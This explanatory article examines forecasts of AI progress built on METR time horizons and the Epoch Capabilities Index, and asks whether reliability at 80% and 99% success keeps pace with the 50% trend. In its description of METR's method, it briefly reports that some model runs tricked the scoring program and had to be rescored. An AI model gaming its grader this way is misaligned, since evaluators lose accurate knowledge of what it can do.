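# Testing AI growth forecasts against tail and outlier benchmark results

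## What is being extrapolated, and what counts as a tail or an outlier?

Most quantitative forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) extend a trend line. The forecaster picks a measure of what the best AI models can do, plots each model's result against its release date, fits a line and extends it into the future. The measure is nearly always some kind of average, such as the share of test questions that a model answers correctly or the length of task that it completes half the time. Because an average can hide the extremes in the data, people checking a forecast also look at the questions that almost no model can answer, the tasks short enough for a model to complete dependably, and the occasional model that lands far from the line.

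The best-known trend line comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an AI safety nonprofit. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors studying METR's chart for signs that the boom is fading or speeding up. The chart plots each model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a given probability. That probability is 50% unless stated otherwise.

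### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. A mid-length task, finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, takes nine minutes. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes a programmer about eight hours, and a few tasks take longer. A program scores every task.

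Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, then do the tasks while being timed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful completion times. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 such attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work, and had to estimate the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

METR then connects the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it work through a task in many steps. The original paper used about eight runs per task, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out a procedure with six. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, a run succeeds when it reaches roughly the score a competent human achieves. METR's staff also look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program, and rescore them.

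The researchers then fit an S-shaped "success curve" that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, it was 2 hours and 17 minutes.

The two hours and 17 minutes is how long a person would need for the task; AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster. GPT-5 also did not have an even chance on every task of that length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the problem rather than someone who knows the project well. When Kwa and colleagues tested real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times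 as long to fix them as its maintainers did.

Finally, METR plots each leading model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fits a straight line, which forecasters extend. A straight line on this scale means a constant doubling time.

The slope of the line is more reliable than the height of any one point on it. If the hour-long tasks in the collection are easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the growth from one model to the next hardly changes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. GPT-5's estimated horizon has also changed. After METR (2026)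 re-estimated its horizons on a larger suite of 228 tasks, Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, read about three hours for GPT-5 off the chart.

Doublings of the time horizon don't all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes humans, instead of assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. The resulting curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A steady doubling time across that range could hide a change in the underlying pace of progress.

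### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons come from one collection of tasks, mostly about software. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, pools many benchmarks (standard tests on which researchers compare models) and gives each model a single score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows

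score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b fixes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer then searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce the known results, in this case 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No model needs to have taken every test, because the overlaps tie the tests together. This lets the index compare an old model with a new one even if no single benchmark could separate both from their rivals.

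What the index lacks is a unit that anyone can picture. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes leaves every predicted score unchanged, and so does adding a constant to both capabilities and difficulties. Ho and colleagues have to pin the scale down by decree, by setting the difficulty of one old language benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its slope to one. On that scale GPT-4 stands at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The difference makes sense mainly to someone who has used both models. (The published index uses a different, rescaled set of numbers.)

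To make their capability scores easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues compared them with METR's time horizons and found a strong correlation (R² = 0.85) between the score and the logarithm of the horizon. The best models' scores had risen by about 0.55 units a year. The paper equates this with the horizon doubling every "around 5 months", though its own conversion formula gives about four.

More recent growth figures are in points on the published index. Epoch AI puts the gain at 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. At 14 points a year, the horizon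 would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months. This is close to what METR finds but hardly confirms it independently, because the rule of thumb is based on METR's horizons.

### How fast the lines have risen

Kwa and colleagues estimated that models' time horizons doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, between 2019 and 2025. They noted that the pace might have picked up since 2024, and their estimate from 2024 models alone was 143 days. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from open-source projects, the same method gave a doubling time of only about 70 days. They suspected the time labels, which may understate how long easy problems take an outside programmer. That would make early models' horizons too short and the later growth look too steep.

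METR's latest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November 2026 and used a suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, citing the news site The Information. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives four months for the chart before the update. The four-month figure can only describe the recent part of that chart, because the full series from 2019 gave seven months.

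| What doubles | Period | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, METR's original tasks | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (95% interval 166–240) | Kwa and colleagues |
| 50% horizon, METR's original tasks | 2024 models only | 143 days | Kwa and colleagues |
| 50% horizon, SWE-bench Verified | Late 2023 through 2024 | About 70 days | Kwa and colleagues |
| Horizon inferred from capability scores | Frontier models up to 2025 | 4 to 5 months | Ho and colleagues |
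| Horizon on METR's chart before the update | Recent models | About 4 months | Newsroom America |
| Horizon in METR's November 2026 report | Recent models | About 3.6 months | Faisal, citing The Information |

A forecast depends heavily on which of these rates it uses. Going from a horizon of 40 hours to one of 167 hours, about a working month, takes just over two doublings, which is more than 14 months at seven months per doubling but less than eight months at 3.6. Cotra (2026) describes facing this choice in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The long-run rate implied a best horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and in January she raised her median guess to 24 hours in case the faster rate was real. By early March she thought 24 hours was far too low, because METR had already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

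Another growth claim concerns a single company, Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent August to October 2026 examining the company's internal data and found that its own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look like a jump.

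### Hard items, high reliability and single outliers

One of the two meanings of "tail" in this debate is the hard end of a benchmark, its longest tasks or most difficult questions. Humanity's Last Exam consists entirely of such questions, written by experts from over 100 fields. The best systems answered about 5% of them correctly at the start of 2025 and about 25% by October (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*). METR's task suite has fewer hard items. Of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 version, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those.

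An average can rise without any improvement on the hardest questions. A model that goes from 40 to 60 correct answers on a test of 100 questions may have gained all 20 on questions of medium difficulty and still fail every one of the hardest 20. Similarly, an average can rise without improvement in every kind of work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October. When broken down by kind of work, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The overall average doesn't show whether the agents got better at writing that code, or by how much.

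The other meaning of "tail" is the failures that remain when a user demands high reliability. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. For GPT-5, which is a few months older, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. So the 50% horizon more than doubled between these two models while the 80% horizon grew by two minutes. This can happen because the two figures depend on different tasks. If a model starts to succeed sometimes on five-hour tasks but still fails as often on half-hour tasks, its 50% horizon rises and its 80% horizon stays the same. Two models with noisy scores show that the gap can widen, but they don't establish a pattern.

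Some critics regard the 50% success threshold as the chart's main defect. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph of 50% success does not measure reliable performance at all, and that nobody has the data at 95% or 99%. METR agrees that it can't supply a 99% horizon. That would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

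An outlier, unlike either kind of tail, is a single model's score far above or below the fitted trend line. Kwa and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3, with a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, was above the long-run trend with a p-value of 0.006, meaning that ordinary scatter around an unchanged trend would rarely put a model so far from the line. They took this as a possible sign that growth had become faster, though one such result could also be a particularly good model on an unchanged trend. The average can rise for years without producing an outlier, if each new record falls close to the trend set by earlier ones. Whether a model is an outlier also depends on the measure. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview alarmed many readers of METR's chart in May 2026, but Marcus pointed out that it was not far off the trend on the ECI.

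Two defects of benchmarks make all these extremes harder to interpret. The first is saturation, when the best models solve nearly everything and the benchmark no longer separates them. METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to bound its horizon from above, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Lee notes that the model's estimate of 12 hours came with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR has since marked all values above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable.

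The other defect is label noise, where some items have a wrong answer key or a faulty automatic test. Ho and colleagues note that such errors can hold scores below 100% however capable the model is. Suppose a model fails five of 100 questions only because they are broken. Those five are a tenth of its failures if it fails 50 questions in total, but half if it fails ten. A score that stalls near the top may therefore reflect errors in the benchmark more than the model's limits.

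## What does steady growth predict about the tail?

A forecaster can't predict 99% reliability, or success on tasks far longer than the 50% horizon, from the horizon's doubling time alone. Those predictions also depend on how quickly a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and on whether that changes from one model to the next. Once a forecaster has fixed both, they can calculate the predictions in a few lines of arithmetic. One surprising result is that fast, steady growth implies slow progress on any one set of hard tasks.

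### METR's formula

METR describes each AI model's success curve with two numbers, the 50% horizon *h* and the slope β. On a task that takes a human the time *t*, the model succeeds with probability

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are (h/t)^β. A task as long as the horizon has even odds. If β is 1, a task half as long has odds of two to one, and a task a tenth as long has odds of ten to one. If β is 0.5, those odds drop to about 1.4 to one and 3.2 to one. For the same horizon, a model with a lower β succeeds less often on tasks shorter than the horizon and more often on longer ones.

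Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate. In a note on its modelling choices, METR writes this "p-horizon" as

t_p = h (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

The bracket equals 1/4 for 80% success and 1/99 for 99% success, so the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/β) and the 99% horizon is *h* divided by 99^(1/β).

Neither divisor depends on *h*. If β stays the same from model to model, the 80% and 99% horizons double whenever the 50% horizon does. All three horizons form parallel lines on a logarithmic chart, with the 80% line 2/β doublings below the 50% line. With a doubling time of four months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length eight months after the 50% horizon if β is 1, and just over 13 months after it if β is 0.6.

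So a short 80% horizon is no evidence against steady growth. If the 80% horizon grows more slowly than the 50% horizon, then under this formula the slope β is not constant. The gap between the two horizons is 2/β doublings, so it widens only if β falls, and the 50% horizon can keep doubling on schedule while that happens.

### How steep is the curve?

Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons on METR's older task suite, 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, differ by a factor of 10.7. Setting 4^(1/β) equal to 10.7 gives a slope β of 0.58, or about 0.6. At 0.6, the 99% horizon is roughly *h*/2,100, which for Opus 4.5 means tasks that take a person eight seconds.

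Earlier models had steeper curves. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) quotes METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, as 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, which give a β of 1.0. GPT-5's figures, 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, give a β of 0.8. Across these three models, β appears to have fallen by about 40% within a year.

There is good reason to doubt this. The success curves for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 have different slopes, so they have to cross, which happens at about seven minutes. On shorter tasks, the older model has the higher predicted success rate. For a one-minute task, the formula gives 98.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 96.5% for Opus 4.5. It's more likely that the fitted curve for Opus 4.5 is too shallow than that a much stronger model really is worse at one-minute tasks.

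METR found that failures on very short tasks can flatten the fitted logistic curve. The curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, but AI models occasionally fail them. If a model succeeds on 90% of a group of tasks where the curve predicted 99.9%, the penalty for that error is so large that the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to reduce it. To measure the effect, METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its results had only improved, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. By the formula, β rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9.

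Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Some tasks labelled as half an hour take people much longer, and the model's failures on them pull its 80% horizon down. Before March 2026, METR also fitted every curve with an unintended penalty on steep slopes, so the Opus 4.5 figures come from a curve that was slightly too shallow.

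The best evidence on whether the slope β differs between models comes from a prediction test in the same note. METR hid one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted various curves to the rest, and checked how well each curve predicted a model's results on the hidden family. The version with a single β for all models predicted best. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently added more noise than information, at least with about 230 tasks. This makes a trend drawn through three individual slopes look weak, though it doesn't prove that the slope is constant.

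A typical slope is probably higher than Opus 4.5's 0.58. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the average on the original tasks as "roughly 0.6" per doubling of task length, which is 0.87 in the natural-log units used here. Calculations based on Opus 4.5's slope therefore lie towards the slow end of what steady growth predicts.

### Slow gains on fixed tasks

Suppose the best model solves 10% of a fixed set of tasks that all have the same length. How long will it be before a model solves 90% of them?

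The odds have to rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. Each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds by 2^β, which is about 1.5 when β is 0.6, so a factor of 81 takes log₂(81)/β = 6.34/0.6 ≈ 10.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, that is about 42 months. By then the 50% horizon is about 1,500 times its starting length.

The gains are also uneven. The table shows success rates on two fixed sets of tasks, one starting at 10% and the other at 1%. Both use a β of 0.6 and a doubling time of four months.

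| Time elapsed | Growth of the 50% horizon | Set that starts at 10% | Set that starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 times | 28% | 3% |
| 2 years | 64 times | 57% | 11% |
| 3 years | 512 times | 82% | 30% |
| 4 years | 4,096 times | 94% | 60% |

Someone who watched only the second set would see almost no change in the first year, even though the 50% horizon had grown eightfold as forecast. Slow progress on the hardest tasks is therefore weak evidence against a forecast of exponential growth, unless it is slower than the forecast implies. Checking this means converting scores into odds, which in this example should multiply by about 3.5 each year on every fixed set, whether the score goes from 1% to 3% or from 57% to 82%. If the factor shrinks from year to year, either growth has slowed or the slope has changed.

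The time needed to go from 10% to 90% success depends on the slope, β. At a slope of 0.87 it takes 7.3 doublings, or 29 months, and at 1.0 it takes about 25 months. A growth rate estimated from success on fixed tasks also depends on the slope. Between March and October 2026, the success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%, which is about three doublings if β is 0.6 and about two if it is 0.87.

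Taken literally, the formula implies that Opus 4.5's chance of success falls to 1% only when a task is 2,100 times as long as the model's horizon, or about five years of full-time work. METR has no tasks longer than about 30 hours, so nobody should believe the curve that far out. On most benchmarks, the hard items are also hard for reasons other than length. The table assumes only that each step of progress multiplies the odds on a given task by the same factor, so it doesn't depend on task lengths.

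### Constant and falling failure rates

The logistic curve describes how success falls with length without explaining why longer tasks defeat a model. Ord offers an explanation from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Suppose that a task is a chain of steps, that failing one step ruins the attempt, and that the model has the same chance of failing in every minute of the time a human would need. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope,

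p = 2^(−t/h),

and the 50% horizon is the model's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Ord uses this to explain why a model that can do one day's work can't simply do two: with an even chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a one-in-four chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord's curve has no adjustable slope. If the 50% horizon is *h*, the 80% horizon is always 0.32*h* and the 99% horizon is *h*/69. Halving the failure rate doubles every horizon, so the horizons grow as parallel lines on a log scale. A logistic curve with constant β also predicts parallel lines, but with different spacing. With a four-month doubling time, the 99% horizon trails the 50% horizon by about two years on Ord's curve and by nearly four years on a logistic curve with a β of 0.6.

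Ord judged by eye that his curve fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as the logistic curve, even though it uses one parameter per model instead of two. His curve gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, close to METR's 15, but gives Opus 4.5 one of 93 minutes, more than three times METR's 27.

Ord had already noticed in 2025 that people don't follow the curve. In METR's data, humans succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, their success rate would drop to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. People may be better at noticing and repairing their mistakes. The result may also come from pooling people of different skill, since a mixture of fast and slow decay falls off more slowly than a single exponential curve. Ord points out that pooling tasks of different difficulty could have the same effect on an AI model's curve.

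In February 2026 he gave up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits the change to Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve,

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

When *k* is 1, this is Ord's original curve. When *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an attempt that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second hour than it was in the first. Hamilton found a *k* below 1 for every AI model. Most values were around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for humans.

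The more important finding for tests of the tail is that *k* hardly changed as models improved. Progress came almost entirely from a lower failure rate at every point of the task, which lengthens all horizons by the same proportion. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to be an exception, because an unusually low *k* would have explained its good 50% horizon and ordinary 80% horizon. He was puzzled to find that its *k* was similar to the others'. This is another reason not to treat that model's wide gap as the start of a trend.

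The next table compares the curves. The last column again assumes a doubling every four months.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Time from 10% to 90% on fixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | h/3.1 | h/69 | 18 months |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | h/6.6 | h/1,160 | 30 months |
| Logistic, β = 0.87 | h/4.9 | h/200 | 29 months |
| Logistic, β = 0.6 | h/10 | h/2,100 | 42 months |

The two middle rows show why a 99% horizon calculated from 50% data deserves little trust. The two curves' predictions for fixed tasks differ by at most a month and their 80% horizons are fairly close, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of nearly six. Ord reports a larger gap when each curve is fitted separately to the same data, with the Weibull curve's 99% horizon a twentieth of the logistic curve's. (Putting 0.6 into both formulas instead makes the Weibull horizon the longer one.) The logistic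 curve fits slightly better, but Ord finds the Weibull more plausible in advance, and he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". The two curves also did about equally well in METR's test on hidden task families.

All of these curves approach 100% success as tasks get shorter, which may also be wrong. One alternative that METR tried caps success at 99.5%, because research on human reliability suggests that people fail even trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. With that cap, there is no 99.9% horizon. If the cap stays fixed, the horizons for success rates below it keep doubling together, but a model's 50% horizon could grow from an hour to a month while the model still fails one trivial task in 200.

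### Does each doubling make tasks equally harder?

The logistic, constant-rate and Weibull curves all measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, and assume that each doubling of that time makes the task harder by the same amount. This assumption fails for tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes. In October 2026, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, analyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty barely increased with human time in that range.

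The first version of the analysis fitted one flexible curve of task difficulty against the time humans take to all the AI models at once. The second version also used which models had solved each task to estimate its difficulty.

A more flexible curve always fits the data used to fit it at least as well as a simpler one, so the statisticians tested theirs on held-out data. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves to four groups at a time and predicted the fifth. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, and both flexible versions did better on all 12 than the logistic curve with a shared slope, which had done best in METR's own comparison. Much of the gain came from six GPT-4-era models with horizons between two and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide.

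Because of the flat stretch, a lagging 80% horizon doesn't always mean that β is falling. Even if ability rises steadily from model to model and the slope β stays constant, the 50% horizon jumps from two minutes to 30 when it reaches the flat stretch, which widens the gap between the two horizons. The gap narrows again when the 80% horizon reaches the same stretch. Telling this pattern apart from a real loss of reliability would take several models in a row, or a success curve that allows for the flat stretch.

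Nguyen and Fithian also looked at repeated runs of the same model on the same task. If each run were an independent draw with the probability that the shared-slope curve predicts, the runs should have all succeeded or all failed in about 60% of these groups, but they did so in 83%. The all-or-nothing pattern in GPT-5's results is therefore widespread, and trying again rarely helps. The finding also fits poorly with random slips as the main cause of failure, because those would make some runs fail and leave others unaffected. It also limits how much repeated runs can show about high reliability, since eight runs on one task provide much less information than single runs on eight tasks.

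Nguyen and Fithian's last result supports part of the original forecast. The second version gives each AI model an ability score that doesn't depend on human times being a good measure of difficulty. After they stretched and shifted these scores to put them on METR's scale, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the second version's own time horizons did. METR's straight line is therefore also a straight line in ability. The calculation doesn't use release dates, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

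Predictions about fixed tasks are therefore safer than predictions in hours. If ability rises steadily and the slope is constant, the odds of success on any given task multiply by the same factor each year, even if its human time is a poor guide to its difficulty. To predict the length of tasks that models can do next year, a forecaster also has to know how difficulty rises with length, and there are no tasks longer than about 30 hours to show this. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve of difficulty against length could turn flat or steep again beyond that point. On a flat stretch the horizon might jump from 50 hours to 500, and on a steep one it might appear to stall. In either case, METR's chart would show an outlier or a trend break even though ability was still growing at its old rate.

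The human times could also bend the curve. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger professionals may have done the harder tasks, a bias the public data can't rule out. If so, the times labeled for the hard tasks are too short for a typical professional, and the chart understates recent growth.

Outside METR's suite, the link between length and difficulty sometimes disappears. METR found that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that decline would put its 50% horizon at more than 1,000 minutes of video, which is not a very informative measure of what the model can do. The price of a freelance programming job was also a poor guide to whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the link was strong for a weak model but weakened for strong ones as scores approached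 the maximum. METR suggests label noise as one possible reason, since a model will fail a question with a wrong answer key however short the question is. A falling β on a nearly saturated benchmark may therefore reflect a few faulty questions.

### Which observation counts against which assumption

| Observation | Assumption it counts against | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| The 80% horizon is far shorter than 0.32h | Constant failure rate | Steady growth, with a logistic or Weibull curve |
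| The 80% horizon keeps doubling more slowly than the 50% horizon | Constant slope, or difficulty that rises evenly with log time | Steady growth of the 50% horizon |
| Failures on very short tasks stop getting rarer as the 50% horizon grows | A success curve that approaches 100% | Steady growth at 50% and 80% |
| Repeated runs nearly always agree | Independent runs | Any of the average success curves |
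| The 50% horizon leaps or stalls, but the odds on fixed tasks rise as before | Difficulty that rises evenly with log time | Steady growth in ability |
| The odds on many fixed tasks, free of label noise, rise by a smaller factor each year | Steady growth in ability, or constant slope | A forecast with a slower rate |

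## Do horizons at 80% reliability and above grow as fast as the 50% horizon?

By METR's figures, the 80% horizon of the best models has grown about as fast as their 50% horizon since 2023, or slightly slower. Most of the difference comes from one model, Claude Opus 4.6, and may be a side effect of how METR fits its curves. There is no measured trend at 99%.

### METR's values at 50% and 80%

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% horizon and that the two grew at nearly the same rate. The table shows later results for some leading models. METR replaced its task suite in January 2026 and removed the unintended penalty on steep slopes in March, so only rows with the same entry in the second column are comparable.

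| Model | Suite and fit | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Original suite | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 |
| o3 (April 2025) | Original suite | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Original suite | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Original suite | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | January 2026 suite | 4 min | 37 s | 6.5 |
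| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | January 2026 suite | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | January 2026 suite | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | January 2026 suite, penalty removed | 12 h | Just over 1 h | About 11 |

On the original suite, the 80% horizon appears to grow more slowly than the 50% horizon. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, which came out nine months apart, the 50% horizon doubled about every four months, while the 80% horizon grew at a rate that would take more than ten months to double it.

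But much of that gap disappeared when METR switched to the January task suite. The switch lengthened Opus 4.5's 50% horizon by about a tenth and its 80% horizon by more than half, so the ratio between the two fell from 10.7 to 7.6, not far from GPT-4's ratio on the same suite.

The January suite also allows a comparison over almost three years. Each doubling time below uses only two models, so it is rougher than a fitted trend. All of them come from before METR removed the penalty.

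| Models compared | Time between releases | Doubling time at 50% | Doubling time at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 months | 5.1 months | 5.3 months |
| GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 months | 4.5 months | 5.2 months |

Up to Opus 4.5, the 50% and 80% horizons grew at almost the same rate. The gap in the bottom row opened in the ten weeks between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, when the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.7 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 1.5.

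That jump is very uncertain because the interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. If the true value were about seven hours, the 50% and 80% horizons would have grown equally fast since GPT-4. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of METR's original paper, wrote in a METR note on its limitations that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true 50% horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

Earlier models don't show a steady widening either. From GPT-4 onwards, the ratio for OpenAI's models on the original suite moved between 4.3 and 6.8 without a clear direction, and it was 5.5 for GPT-4 and 5.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released more than two and a half years later. Opus 4.5's 10.7 was the highest of any model, but two models from mid-2025 had also been above 7: xAI's Grok 4 and a version of DeepSeek's R1. (OpenAI's internal research tasks, which Naam uses to argue that growth at 80% success is much slower,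 are a separate series.)

### Two numbers fix the whole curve

METR calculates the 80% horizon from the 50% horizon and the slope, and it fits both to all of the model's runs. A surprising result on a ten-second or 20-hour task can therefore change the 80% horizon, even if the model's results on half-hour tasks stay the same.

A model can therefore improve and still get a shorter 80% horizon, as Kwa points out in his note for METR. If a new model solves some very long tasks that its predecessor nearly always failed, the fitted curve flattens to fit those successes. A flatter curve implies more failures on shorter tasks, even if the model fails no more of them than before.

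Failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, ran the check described earlier, which counted every task under 15 minutes as solved by Opus 4.6. This change cut the ratio between the model's two horizons from about 11 to just over four, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. So occasional failures on tasks that take a person a few minutes, or even seconds, may account for most of Opus 4.6's apparent lack of reliability on tasks of an hour or two.

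Opus 4.6 also seems to have raised the long end of the curve. Barry compared it with Opus 4.5 on the publicly available tasks in the suite, including RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. On one of these, Opus 4.5 failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. On three others, the success rate rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. When Barry left out the public tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

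Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks. Barry thinks the gains are probably real, since the model is good at this kind of optimisation problem elsewhere. Barry also thinks they show how much a handful of tasks can move the estimate. The choice of tasks affects the 80% horizon too, which got somewhat shorter for most recent models without the public tasks.

Barry then tried eleven other ways of turning the same results into a success curve. Some kept the logistic shape but allowed for a small chance of failure on any task. Others dropped the fixed shape and took a smoothed average of success at each task length. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A curve that did both to the full extent would cut the ratio between the two horizons to about a third of its original value, which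 would again return Opus 4.6 to the level of early 2025.

Errors in the human times probably also make models look less reliable than they are. Barry estimated this effect by adding increasingly large random errors to the task lengths and recalculating the horizons each time. He then extended the trend backwards to estimate the horizons that perfectly accurate times would have given. He roughly estimated that 80% horizons should be about 20% longer, though he couldn't rule out anything from no change to 50% longer.

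Most of these corrections narrow the gap for recent models. They are not independent, and leaving out the public tasks shortens both horizons, but on balance the published figures probably understate how fast the 80% horizon grew.

A researcher can't use a logistic curve with one slope for all models to look for a slowdown at 80%, because the shared slope makes the 50% and 80% horizons double at the same rate however the models perform. The curve did predict best in Barry's test, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that it beats METR's version with separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures of accuracy.

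A real test needs a curve whose upper part can move independently of its lower part. Kwa recommends a flexible curve whose only restriction is that the success rate can't rise as tasks get longer. He says METR didn't use one in the original paper because the 80% horizon was "kind of an afterthought", the researchers wanted a method that readers could follow, and their calculations involved around 300,000 separate fits. The suite also had too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters, which would be the hardest of these problems to fix.

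### METR's longer tasks of November 2026

METR has since added more tasks, mainly long ones. According to Newsroom America, the November 2026 report by Kinniment and colleagues uses tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, and also more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks require judgment, which is harder to score automatically than whether a program runs.

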